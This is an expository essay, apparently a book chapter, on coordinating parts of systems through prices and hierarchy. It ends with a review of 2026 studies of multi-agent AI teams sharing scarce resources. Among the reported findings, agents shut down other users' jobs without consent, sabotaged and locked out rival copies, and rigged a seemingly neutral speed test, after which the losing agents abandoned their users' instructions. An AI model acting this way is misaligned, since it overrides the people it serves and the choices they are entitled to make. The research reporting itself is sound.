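*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gave a general account of where such boundaries work. Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and decision-making, called a system *nearly decomposable* if the links between its parts are weak but not negligible compared with the links inside them. He claimed that each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on their behaviour only in aggregate in the long run.

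His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. With two cubicles in each of two rooms, the temperatures might change like this:

| Time | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10° and 20° | 20° and 30° |
| Hours later | About 15° in both cubicles | About 25° in both cubicles |
| Days later | About 20° in both cubicles | About 20° in both cubicles |

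After a few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the temperatures will change. Simon compared departments in an organisation to these rooms because people deal mostly with colleagues in their own department.

The weak links still matter over a long enough period. The slow leak between the rooms has no visible effect in the first hours, but it eventually warms room A from 15° to 20°. Many weak links can also add up. If an extra unit of output in one department harms each of 100 others by 0.05, each link looks unimportant, but the total harm is 5. And a weak link can have a large effect near a threshold. If a computer in room A shuts down at 18°, a leak too small to notice from hour to hour will eventually stop it. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post on the philosophy of social science, notes that non-linearity is a problem for Simon's view.

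Simon acknowledged that consumption is one large exception in the economy. Most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but households buy from nearly all of them, so consumption is not a weakly linked part.

Simon argued that nearly decomposable systems are common because they are easier to build. In his parable, two watchmakers assemble watches of 1,000 parts, and an interruption makes any unfinished assembly fall to pieces. One builds stable units of ten parts, then combines these ten at a time. The other has to finish all 1,000 parts without stopping. Simon estimated that if each added part carries a 1 per cent chance of interruption, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long as the first. (An exact calculation gives about 2,000.) He also admitted that nearly decomposable systems may seem common because we fail to understand systems without this structure.

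### One price for three users

If parts affect one another only in an aggregate way, a single number may be enough to coordinate them. *Dual decomposition* is a method for finding that number. Suppose three users share a capacity of 12, and x units are worth log x to the first, 2 log x to the second and 3 log x to the third, using natural logarithms. The problem is

maximise log x₁ + 2 log x₂ + 3 log x₃, with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 12.

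Only the shared limit prevents the users from deciding separately. The method replaces the limit with a price, λ, and repeats three steps:

1. A centre posts the price.
2. Each user chooses the amount that maximises its own value minus what it pays. For a user with value w log x, a little more is worth w/x per unit, so it stops where w/x = λ and asks for w/λ.
3. The centre adds up the demand. It raises the price if demand exceeds 12 and lowers it if demand falls short.

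The table starts at a price of 1. In each round, the centre changes the price by 0.04 times the difference between demand and capacity.

| Round | Price | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Total demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.32 | 2.63 | 3.95 | 7.89 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.68 | 3.36 | 5.04 | 10.07 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 1.93 | 3.86 | 5.78 | 11.57 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.99 | 3.99 | 5.98 | 11.97 |

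The price settles at 0.5, where the users take 2, 4 and 6. We can show that this allocation is the best by subtracting λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 12) from the total value. For any fixed price λ, the result is a sum of one term for each user and the constant 12λ, so the problem is separable. At 0.5, the users' choices maximise this expression, and the subtracted term is zero because demand equals capacity, so the maximum equals their total value. For any other allocation within the limit, the subtracted term is zero or negative, so the total value is no greater than the expression and therefore no greater than the maximum.

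The users never disclose how much they value the capacity. The centre needs only their total demand, and even if it knew that all their value functions were logarithmic, it could work out only that the three weights add up to 6. At a price of 0.5, one more unit for any user would take away a unit worth about 0.5 to another, so the price acts as a corrective charge that nobody had to calculate in advance.

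### Planning with quantities

The centre can also hand out quantities and ask for prices in return. Suppose it starts by giving each user 4 units and asks what one more unit would be worth, which economists call a *shadow price*. The answers are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so it moves a unit from the first user to the third. With 3, 4 and 5 units, the answers are 0.33, 0.5 and 0.6. After it moves another unit the same way, all three answers are 0.5 and the users again have 2, 4 and 6 units.

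In *Two-Level Planning*, Kornai and Liptak (1965) proposed a method of this kind for a national economy. They worked in Hungary, where the state planned production. Their method divides one enormous linear programme for the whole economy among sectors. The centre allocates resources, and each sector solves its own problem and reports its shadow prices.

Kornai and Lipták treated the exchange as a game between the centre and the team of sectors. They proved that, under regularity conditions, the value of the game equals the highest yield the undivided plan could achieve. They used *fictitious play*, in which each side repeatedly responds to the other's past moves, instead of solving the game directly. They then applied the method to a long-term model of the economy.

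Allocating quantities has a practical advantage over setting prices. As Boyd and colleagues point out, the plan stays within the limit at every step, so the centre can stop early and still use it. With prices, the users' requests may exceed the limit until the end. At a price of 0.25, the three users would ask for 24 units, twice the amount available. But a centre that allocates quantities needs a separate answer from each user and so learns more about them.

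Factories and power systems have to keep running while someone works out the best plan. In *Control and Coordination in Hierarchical Systems*, Findeisen, Bailey and colleagues (1980) studied controllers that use measurements from the running system to correct their decisions. They describe two ways to divide the work. A *multilevel* system gives each subsystem its own controller and goal, with a higher unit to coordinate them. A *multilayer* system divides control by how often decisions change. In a furnace, for example, the lowest layer might hold the temperature at its target from second to second, the next might reset the target every hour, and the top layer might update the model of the furnace every month.

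The lowest layer can reach a target without information about why it is best. This arrangement fits Simon's description of systems that change quickly within their parts and slowly between them. But it can't be strictly optimal, because conditions change between the upper layers' updates.

### Congestion control on the internet

Computers that send data over the internet share links much as the three users share their capacity. Most follow a set of rules called TCP (Transmission Control Protocol). Under its traditional versions, a computer gradually speeds up while its data gets through and slows down sharply when it detects congestion. The congestion signals act as prices. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) proved in *Rate control in communication networks* that generalised versions of such rules settle at the optimum for the whole network if the global objective is a sum of logarithmic values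 like those in the example.

*Optimization Flow Control—I* (Low and Lapsley, 1999) divides the centre's job among the links and senders in a network. Each link adjusts its own price according to the traffic it receives, and each sender responds to the sum of the prices along its route. Suppose there are two links, each able to carry 12 units. One sender needs both links, two others need one each (a different link for each sender), and x units are worth log x to every sender. Each link's price settles at 1/8. The two senders that use one link get 8 units each, while the sender that uses both faces a total price of 1/4 and gets 4 units.

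Solving the problem centrally would require knowing every sender's valuation and coordinating potentially all of them. Low and Lapsley's method needs neither, and in a prototype it adapted to slow changes in the network. Its basic version had to send prices explicitly, which the internet of the time couldn't do, so they developed a version that uses single-bit marks instead.

*A duality model of TCP and queue management algorithms* (Low, 2003) extended this account to rules already in use, which engineers had designed by trial and judgement without writing down a global objective. *Layering as Optimization Decomposition* (Chiang, Low and colleagues, 2007) describes how researchers work backwards from a protocol to the objective it implicitly maximises. For example, lecture slides from Princeton University match TCP Vegas, a version of TCP, to logarithmic values. *An Empirical Validation of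 a Duality Model of TCP and Queue Management* (Athuraliya and Low, 2001) tested the model with simulations.

People who know the objective can question it. If every sender values a speed of x at log x, doubling the speed of an overnight backup counts as much as doubling the speed of a video call. Chiang and colleagues also treat the usual division of network software into layers, such as routing and congestion control, as one of many ways to divide the problem. Another division may be more efficient but harder to manage.

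### Lumpy choices, late signals and strategic users

In the example with three users, each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Prices can fail when this isn't true, as with jobs that can only run with a fixed amount of capacity. Suppose one job needs 10 units and is worth 11, another needs 6 and is worth 9, and the capacity is still 12. They can't both run, so the best plan is to run the first.

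| Price per unit | Who asks for capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.5 | Nobody | Value 0 |
| Between 1.1 and 1.5 | The second job only | Value 9 |
| Below 1.1 | Both jobs | 16 units, more than the capacity |

No price selects the first job alone, because the second is worth more per unit. Mathematicians call such problems *non-convex*. Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, noted that most schemes for dividing large problems needed strong convexity conditions, and that newer ones relaxed these by exchanging more information. Internet routing has a similar difficulty when all of a sender's data must take one route. Wang, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Cross-Layer Optimization in TCP/IP networks*, proved that if the network uses congestion prices to choose routes as well as speeds, an equilibrium exists only when using one route per sender performs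 as well as splitting the data across several. Even then, the equilibrium can be unstable.

Users can also be undecided when the problem is convex. If 12 units are available and two users value every unit at exactly 1, up to 10 units each, they ask for 20 units in total when the price is just below 1 and none when it is just above. At exactly 1 they are indifferent, so even the correct price doesn't determine how they should share the 12 units. *Multiple-response agents* (2025) partly addresses this by having each agent give several answers that are close to its best, which makes it easier to find a combination that fits but loses some value.

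Late signals can make a good rule unstable. With the three original users, a step of 0.04 works well, but if they respond to prices that are two rounds old, the price swings around 0.5 without settling. Halving the step to 0.02 lets it settle. Low and Lapsley proved that their method works even with long and varying delays if the gaps between updates have an upper limit and the step is small enough. However, a small step slows adjustment, which matters if capacity or demand changes quickly.

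The method also assumes that users answer honestly. If the price is only a signal and nobody pays it, the third user can behave as if its weight were 30 instead of 3. The price then settles at 2.75 and this user takes 10.9 of the 12 units. On the internet, a sender whose software ignores congestion signals can gain in the same way.

If the users do pay, the third one gains by asking for less. It does best by acting as if its weight were about 1.85. This lowers the price to 0.40, and the user gets 4.6 units instead of 6. Its value minus payment rises from 2.38 to 2.71, but the total value to all three users falls from 8.84 to 8.67. With thousands of users, one user's demand would hardly move the price, so a user would gain little by asking for less. Clarke payments would remove the incentive in small groups too, but each user would then have to report what every possible amount is worth to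 it, which it could keep private with prices alone.

### Two controllers with the same goal

Coordination can be hard even when the parts of a system have no conflicting objectives. *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) describes a problem with two controllers that share one objective.

A machine starts at a distance x₀ from its target, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The first controller measures x₀ exactly and can move the machine to x₁, with a penalty of 0.04(x₁ − x₀)². The second can then move it any distance without penalty, but it measures x₁ with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. It subtracts its estimate, u, from x₁, and the remaining distance adds a penalty of (x₁ − u)². Both controllers are designed to minimise the average total penalty.

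Witsenhausen found a pair of rules with an average penalty of about 0.40, compared with 0.96 for the best pair of linear rules. His first controller moves the machine to +5 if it starts on the positive side and to −5 if it starts on the negative side. The second then has to distinguish only two positions that are 10 apart, and almost never confuses them. Many engineers had expected linear rules, such as "always move 4 per cent of the way back", to be best for such problems, but mathematicians had proved this only for a single controller with perfect memory.

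The first controller's move therefore also serves as a message. This explains why a gradual search can miss the better design. Witsenhausen proved that if one controller follows a linear rule, the other's best response is also linear. The best linear pair is therefore an equilibrium, although the other design would work better for both controllers. They have to change their rules together to reach it, like the two departments stuck with an old file format.

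The exact solution for the original figures is still unknown, and Lu and Li (2026) explain why in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. Linear rules are always best if the standard deviation of the starting distance is at most half that of the second controller's error. Otherwise they are best only if the penalty for moving the machine early is large enough. For the original starting spread, the coefficient on that penalty has to be at least 3.9, about 100 times its original value. When the penalty is too small for linear rules to be best, the first controller's best rule can't be *tame*, a class that includes any rule made of finitely many pieces written with polynomials, exponentials and logarithms.

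That result rules out an ordinary formula for the best rule, but simpler rules may still perform nearly as well. In *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, Grover and Sahai (2010) studied variants of the problem with bounded errors. Rules that round the machine's position to a few fixed points came within a constant factor of optimal, while linear rules could be worse by any factor. Grover and Sahai also argue that the core difficulty remains even if the controllers have a separate channel for messages.

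Witsenhausen expected such problems in space missions, air traffic and high-speed ground transport, where controllers are far apart and communication is slow, noisy or costly. Varaiya concluded more generally from such results that designers should divide control only when physical or institutional constraints require it, because finding the best rules for a team appeared to take much more computation than finding them for one decision-maker.

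### Merging a maker and a retailer

Without such a constraint, the parts can merge and let a coordinator choose for both. The standard example is *double marginalisation*, which economists trace to Spengler's *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950). A manufacturer with no production costs sells to a retailer, who can sell q units to the public at a price of 12 − q each. Neither has competitors.

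If the maker charges w per unit, the retailer earns (12 − q − w)q, and it earns the most by selling q = (12 − w)/2 units. The maker therefore earns w(12 − w)/2, which is highest at w = 6. The retailer then adds a margin of 3. A merged firm would maximise (12 − q)q.

| | Separate firms | Merged firm |
|---|---|---|
| Price to the public | 9 | 6 |
| Units sold | 3 | 6 |
| Profit | 18 for the maker and 9 for the retailer, 27 in total | 36 |
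| Buyers' gain | 4.5 | 18 |

The retailer's margin creates an externality, because every sale it discourages costs the maker 6. If the retailer and maker merge, the combined firm takes that loss into account, and buyers benefit as well. A merger of two rival makers could also raise their joint profit, but typically by charging buyers more.

Contracts can achieve the same result without a merger. The maker could charge the retailer a fixed fee and nothing per unit. The retailer would then sell 6 units and earn 36 before the fee, so any fee between 18 and 27 would leave both firms better off. But the firms would have to agree on what the market is worth. If only the retailer knows demand, it has a reason to understate demand to get a lower fee. One advantage of merging is that a common owner can inspect the retailer's accounts.

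Firms usually sell more than one product, which makes the effect of a vertical merger on buyers less certain. Luco and Marshall (2020), in *The Competitive Impact of Vertical Integration by Multiproduct Firms*, examined mergers between American soft-drink companies and their bottlers, some of which also bottled rival brands. Prices fell for the products that no longer carried two margins but rose for the other products the merged firm sold. A bottler that now belongs to a cola company earns more on each bottle of cola, so it gains by raising the price of a rival drink and steering customers towards the cola. The merged firm considers how its prices affect the cola company's profits, but not how they affect the rival brand and its buyers.

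A merger also makes one management responsible for decisions that two used to make. Simon observed that a person can carry on only one conversation at a time, and Findeisen and colleagues list people's limited capacity to make decisions among the reasons for dividing control. As a firm grows, its managers have to delegate again. The purchasing and assembly departments had the same owner from the start, but purchasing still bought the wrong component.

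A merger can also weaken incentives. Suppose the retailer has to put in effort that costs it 1, and without this effort the highest price at which it can sell q units falls to 10 − q. When the maker charges 6, an independent retailer earns 8 after the cost of its effort and only 4 without it, so it makes the effort, and the two firms earn 26 together. After a merger, a shop manager on a fixed salary earns no more by making the effort. Without it, the merged firm earns at most 25, less than the two firms earned separately.

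The merged firm could give the manager a tenth of the shop's profit. The effort raises that profit from 25 to 36, so the manager gains 1.1, which covers the cost of the effort. But if the firm charges the shop 6 in its accounts for each unit it receives, the effort raises the shop's profit only from 4 to 9. The manager's share of that gain is 0.5, which doesn't cover the cost. The manager then makes no effort and sells 2 units at 8 each, and the firm earns only 16.

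## What happens when AI agents each serve a different user

The maker and the retailer could merge because one owner could buy both. People who share a calendar, a budget or a codebase can't merge, but they can choose between one AI agent that decides for all of them and a separate agent for each. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests which arrangement serves the group better. In a summary of the work, Paliskara and colleagues mention products that already bring different users' agents together. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, lets several people's agents add to one group order, and Slack puts coding agents into a whole team's chat channels.

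The study compared three ways for AI agents to serve users who have separate goals and share a resource that can't satisfy all of them. A *coordinator* is a single agent that receives every user's request. In a *talking team*, each user has an agent, and the agents can message one another. A *silent team* is the same except that the agents can't message one another.

| Environment | What the users share | Scenarios | Measure of success |
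|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | An overnight allowance for running AI models | 25 | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible |
| Merge queue | One or two machines that test code before a release | 3 | Value of the code changes that make the release, as a share of the best feasible |
| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | 24 | The urgent patient gets a slot in time and the displaced patient gets a new one |
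| Personal assistant | A group order or booking | 25 | The final order honours one user's special request |

Paliskara and colleagues usually ran each of the 77 scenarios 20 times per arrangement. They used up to five models: Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8-max from Alibaba. They chose requests that any of the models could handle alone, so that differences would come from coordination rather than skill. Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four environments.

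### Sixteen agents and one budget

In the research-budget environment, 4 to 16 researchers each ask an agent to run a queue of jobs overnight. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens (the small pieces of text AI companies use to measure usage), but the budget is 100 million. Each researcher explains the deadlines for their own jobs and what happens if those deadlines are missed. The agents have to use these explanations to work out which jobs matter most.

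| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Talking team | 30% | 12% |
| Silent team | 7% | 2% |

How the agents were organised mattered about as much as which model was used, since a Sonnet 5 coordinator did slightly better than a team of Opus 5 agents that talked to each other.

Some agents grabbed too much, as the example of the boats on the lake would predict. The GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs and Opus 5 agents never did. But many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol. Selfishness can't explain this inaction, because a selfish agent would have started its own user's jobs.

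Larger teams also spent more of the budget on work that was never finished, and this was the factor most closely linked to their lower scores. For example, two jobs might each need the whole budget and be worth nothing until complete. If both start, each uses half the budget and neither finishes.

Runs in which agents interfered with other users' jobs usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Stopping a trivial job to make room for a vital one raises the total score, which doesn't count the annoyance of the researcher whose job was stopped.

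Paliskara and colleagues then gave the Claude teams a lead, an extra agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. At every size, teams with any version of the lead did better than teams without one, even when the lead could only give advice. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not.

The gap was smaller in the merge queue, where four users each want a bug fix in the next release and there isn't time to test every fix. Teams achieved 81 per cent of the best feasible value with Opus 5 and 78 per cent with Sonnet 5, while the coordinators achieved 92 and 93 per cent. When Paliskara and colleagues compared pairs of fixes, they found that the teams had merged the more valuable one first in 19 to 49 per cent of cases, no better than a random order.

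A lead helped here too, if it and all the agents knew the release manager's priorities and the lead began by announcing which fix to drop. Teams then reached 97 per cent, though with only five runs per scenario. Without a lead, Opus 5 agents did about as well if they knew the priorities, and so did Sonnet 5 agents if they were also told to drop the last fix. The best plan leaves one user's fix out of the release, so that user's agent must usually have given way for teams to score this well.

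### Urgent patients in a full clinic

In the clinic, an urgent patient can get an appointment only if somebody moves a routine appointment, so each booking has an externality. Between 17 and 52 patients call during a morning, and in the team arrangements each has a separate agent. In half the scenarios a patient gives all the relevant facts in one call, and in the other half the facts arrive over two to five calls. The table gives success rates in per cent, first for the talking team and then for the coordinator.

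| Model | Facts in one call | Facts over several calls |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 71.1 / 83.3 | 70.2 / 84.6 |
| Sonnet 5 | 85.2 / 88.7 | 44.8 / 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8 / 96.8 | 56.9 / 92.6 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6 / 89.9 | 44.9 / 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5 / 92.1 | 67.9 / 76.3 |

Sonnet 5 and the two GPT models had little trouble working as teams unless the facts came in pieces, whereas Opus 5's gap was about as large when the facts came all at once. In the scenarios with several calls, the responsible agent had all the facts by its last action for 57 per cent of the patients that Opus 5 teams missed. It often booked the patient for a later day, which left the routine appointment in place but missed the deadline. Sonnet 5 agents more often offered something other than an appointment, such as a place on a waiting list or advice on self-care. For 53 per cent of the patients they missed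 when the facts were scattered, no single agent ever had all the facts.

Teams of agents that exchanged messages did better than silent teams with only one model, GPT-5.6-terra. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for teams that exchanged messages. The silent agents could still read the shared calendar and patient notes, which may have been all the communication they needed.

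Better instructions helped much more. The most effective set told every agent not to refer urgent patients to any alternative to a same-day visit, to act on what other callers, such as relatives, said about a patient, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent with Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent with Sonnet 5. The coordinators had reached 84.3 and 74.2 per cent respectively.

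Those coordinators worked without the new instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that a well-instructed team beats a well-instructed coordinator. The rule about same-day visits also forbids exactly the responses the scoring counts as failures. Much of the gain for Opus 5 probably came from this rule, since three sets of instructions that included it gave results within two points of each other. In McKean's terms, the agents had received a criterion closer to the one the clinic's managers would apply.

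### A message that nobody had read yet

In the personal-assistant environment, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people arrange a meal or a trip. The food order has a spending cap, and the travellers' payments for a booking must add up to its price, so one person's request changes what is left for the rest. One user in each group makes a special request, such as paying more than an even share so others can pay less, or eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured this request about twice as often as the talking teams, and silent teams rarely honoured it.

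In 94 to 99 per cent of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had received it before checking out in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs, because it could act while messages were still waiting. It honoured 56 to 68 per cent of the requests it had received by then and 19 to 36 per cent of those it had not.

Paliskara and colleagues reran team episodes that had failed, with different changes to the system.

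| Change | Opus 5 runs that now succeeded | Sonnet 5 runs that now succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No checkout until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on each item and confirmation from its owner | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Simply rerunning the failed runs fixed 30 to 45 per cent of them, so many of the failures were bad luck. Making agents read their messages raised the share fixed by about 30 percentage points. Adding a lead agent did not raise it, although a lead had been very useful with the research budget.

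Some problems remained even when agents read the messages. In 65 to 77 per cent of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent changed the order in a way that contradicted the special request. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent also made an unfounded claim about somebody. A Claude model identified these claims, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against those of people. They also do not claim that either problem caused the lower success rate.

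### Motive, information or responsibility

Unlike each agent in a team, a coordinator serves every user instead of one, sees all their requests, and can't leave the work to anyone else. Because these differences occur together, we can't tell from the gap between the two arrangements which one matters. The repairs are more informative because each changes less.

Responsibility seems to have been the main problem with the research budget, where large teams mostly stood by until a lead took charge. Information was the main problem in the group orders and, for Sonnet 5, in the clinic. In the merge queue and, for Opus 5, in the clinic, agents had the facts about their own users but weren't clear on what the group should put first.

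The evidence for conflicting motives is weaker. None of the successful repairs changed whom an agent worked for. Agents in the merge queue gave up their own user's fix once they knew the release manager's priorities, as a purchasing department might switch components after a call from assembly. The factory, by contrast, still makes 12 units even when it knows about the laundry's losses. The agents may have been more willing to give way because their users had asked for a result without telling them to fight for it, and because the scenarios left room for compromise. Agents marketed on their ability to get customers the best slot might behave differently.

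Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The agents could talk freely and had no rival users to serve. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 per cent of cases, while groups of other Claude models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent.

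### Teams that share a goal

If conflicting users aren't the main problem, teams of agents that share a goal should run into trouble too. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same twelve tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents with different roles. Two tasks were software projects, and ten were consulting briefs based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One brief asked for a plan to increase a regional bank's profits. In the real case, the lender had done this through discriminatory loans.

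Teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on the ethical standards that Anthropic publishes for its models. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of that gap came from single agents refusing the job, but 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues removed refusals. A refusal also has less effect in a team. When one agent declined to take part, the others stopped emailing it and finished the proposal without it.

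The cause is easier to see in a software task from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). The agents write a program that decides which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in the task if missed. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program must catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. There are 28 cases, so it must treat at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445 even if it discharges the other 73. The program can't meet both goals, so the agents have to decide which one to sacrifice.

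In the team version, a manager splits the program among eight coders. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than with a single agent for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points lower for Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower for Opus 4.6. The drop was only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. The gap between team and single agent was not always larger for more capable models, and on another task it was smallest for Mythos Preview.

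Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for somebody else. The coders were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed that it would miss patients, they were more likely to treat this as outside their assignment. Group chats and ordinary code reviews didn't reliably help. The team again did as well as a single agent when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and made one coder responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. The single agent is only a basis for comparison, though, because a hospital with a fixed budget might have preferred the cheaper program, and neither arrangement could meet both goals.

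Teams do well when the work is close to separable. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. One agent's oversight didn't spoil another's work, and the Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws. In the code searched by both the team and agents working alone, the team found about as many flaws for the same amount of computing. Building a game together was harder. Teams of older models wrote hundreds of changes that conflicted and never made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files, as Simon would have predicted. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged a high share of their changes while also doing substantial work in the same files.

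### A flooded queue and a fight over a server

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent had a reason to make more requests, but the extra requests left less bandwidth for every agent, including the one making them.

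That figure comes from a single run, and Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs an orderly queue would have handled. Anthropic does suggest why the collapse was so sudden. Copies of one model tend to act alike in similar circumstances, so if one floods the queue, the others probably will too. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a codebase the same name.

Anthropic also created a conflict that no schedule could resolve. Three copies of a model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

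Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. More capable models did not always show more restraint. Mythos agents often locked out their rivals before making peace.

The agents kept fighting after they had discovered one another, so their motives clearly mattered. The way some of them made peace also makes it unclear whom they were serving. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which version of the program ran fastest and let the winner keep it. The agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions, though the users had not agreed to any contest. In many other runs, the agents cleaned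 up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide, which takes longer but leaves the choice with the people who gave the conflicting orders.

### Do smarter agents cause more overload?

Johnson (2026) argues in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that agents' sophistication can itself be harmful when a resource is scarce. In his game, seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that can serve only C of them, such as charging points for electric cars. If C or fewer try, those who tried gain a point and those who held back lose one. If more than C try, the resource overloads and the scores reverse.

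The simplest agents each try with probability C/7. With two charging points, each of the seven cars tries two sevenths of the time, so two cars try on average. More complex agents use small language models to forecast demand from recent rounds, and outside software that knows C turns each forecast into a probability of trying. Some agents also learn whether to follow their forecast or go against it, and the most complex ones form groups with agents that behave like them.

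When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the simplest agents overloaded the resource least. Above that point, agents with diverse models and learning did best and almost never overloaded it. When the resource had room for only one agent, the group-forming agents overloaded it in 91.5 per cent of rounds. Some of them still did very well individually, because an agent gains a point by holding back during an overload.

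Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging points should give them all identical cheap software. But the designer of the simplest agents set them to try for a place at the right rate, C/7, where C is the number of places, while the other agents have to rely on forecasts. With one place, seven agents that each try a seventh of the time overload it in about 26 per cent of rounds. If the designer had ignored capacity and set the same agents to try half the time, they would overload it in 94 per cent of rounds, slightly more than the group-forming agents did. With one place at least, building in the capacity could account for the whole difference.

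Johnson's result about herds is more convincing. Learning agents with identical models caused the most overload under scarcity because they could all move together. Forming groups reduced the overload by splitting the herd, typically into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. The size of the swings in demand depends on the sum of the squares of the group sizes, which is 19 (9 + 9 + 1) for these groups and 49 for a single herd of seven.

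The models were small and old, with at most 410 million parameters, although Johnson considers this realistic for cheap devices that run offline. He also reports that GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than smaller models in the same game. This result supports the claim in his title more directly, but newer models have since overtaken all three.

Overload is also an incomplete measure of success, because agents that never try to charge never overload the charging points. Anyone who cares how many cars get charged also has to count unused places.

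### Nine agents and eight places

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) is mainly about unused capacity. Sixteen agents each need one of two servers to process a job before a deadline. Server A breaks down and recovers, but the status report is late and still lists it as unavailable. Server B works throughout and can take two jobs a round.

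An agent first has to discover that A is working. In one version of the test, none of the Claude Haiku 5.5 agents tried A until Ezaki and colleagues added a short explanation that it might recover, after which 99 per cent did. When the explanation came with a shorter status report, which left out details such as the time of each reading, only 1 per cent tried A.

A harder problem arose after the discovery, when nine agents were left with one round to go. A could take 6 jobs and B 2. Ezaki and colleagues showed all nine agents a correct record of a successful request to A.

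| Requests to A | Requests to B | Jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |

Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol sent nearly every request to A and finished about 6 jobs. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite leaned towards B and finished 4.88 on average. So A was overloaded while B was idle. This reconciles the result with Johnson's, because both come from agents that act alike.

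More self-interest would have helped, so greed isn't to blame. If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a six in nine chance of a place there but is certain of one at B. Haiku agents all chose A even when they knew that nine jobs remained.

Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a random number without saying what it was for. When the nine agents had different numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol's average rose from 6.00 to 7.25 jobs and Gemini's from 5.04 to 7.25. When all nine had the same number, Sol averaged only 5.12 and Gemini 5.50, although the overall share of requests to A was almost the same as with different numbers. Haiku and Luna hardly responded to the numbers. Haiku did better with an explicit rule that agents with a number below 0.22 had to use B and the rest A. Haiku and Sol followed this rule exactly and averaged 7.46 jobs. The fishers of Alanya got a similar result by drawing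 lots for their fishing sites.

Crowding does no harm if there is enough room or time. Suppose n jobs remain, with h rounds to go, and the servers can take a and b jobs a round. If everyone keeps choosing A, the number of jobs lost is

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha).

With nine jobs and one round, this is 8 − 6 = 2. With two rounds it is 9 − 9 = 0, because A can handle all the jobs by itself. A team of agents may therefore look well coordinated until the system gets busy.

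### Aligning one agent at a time

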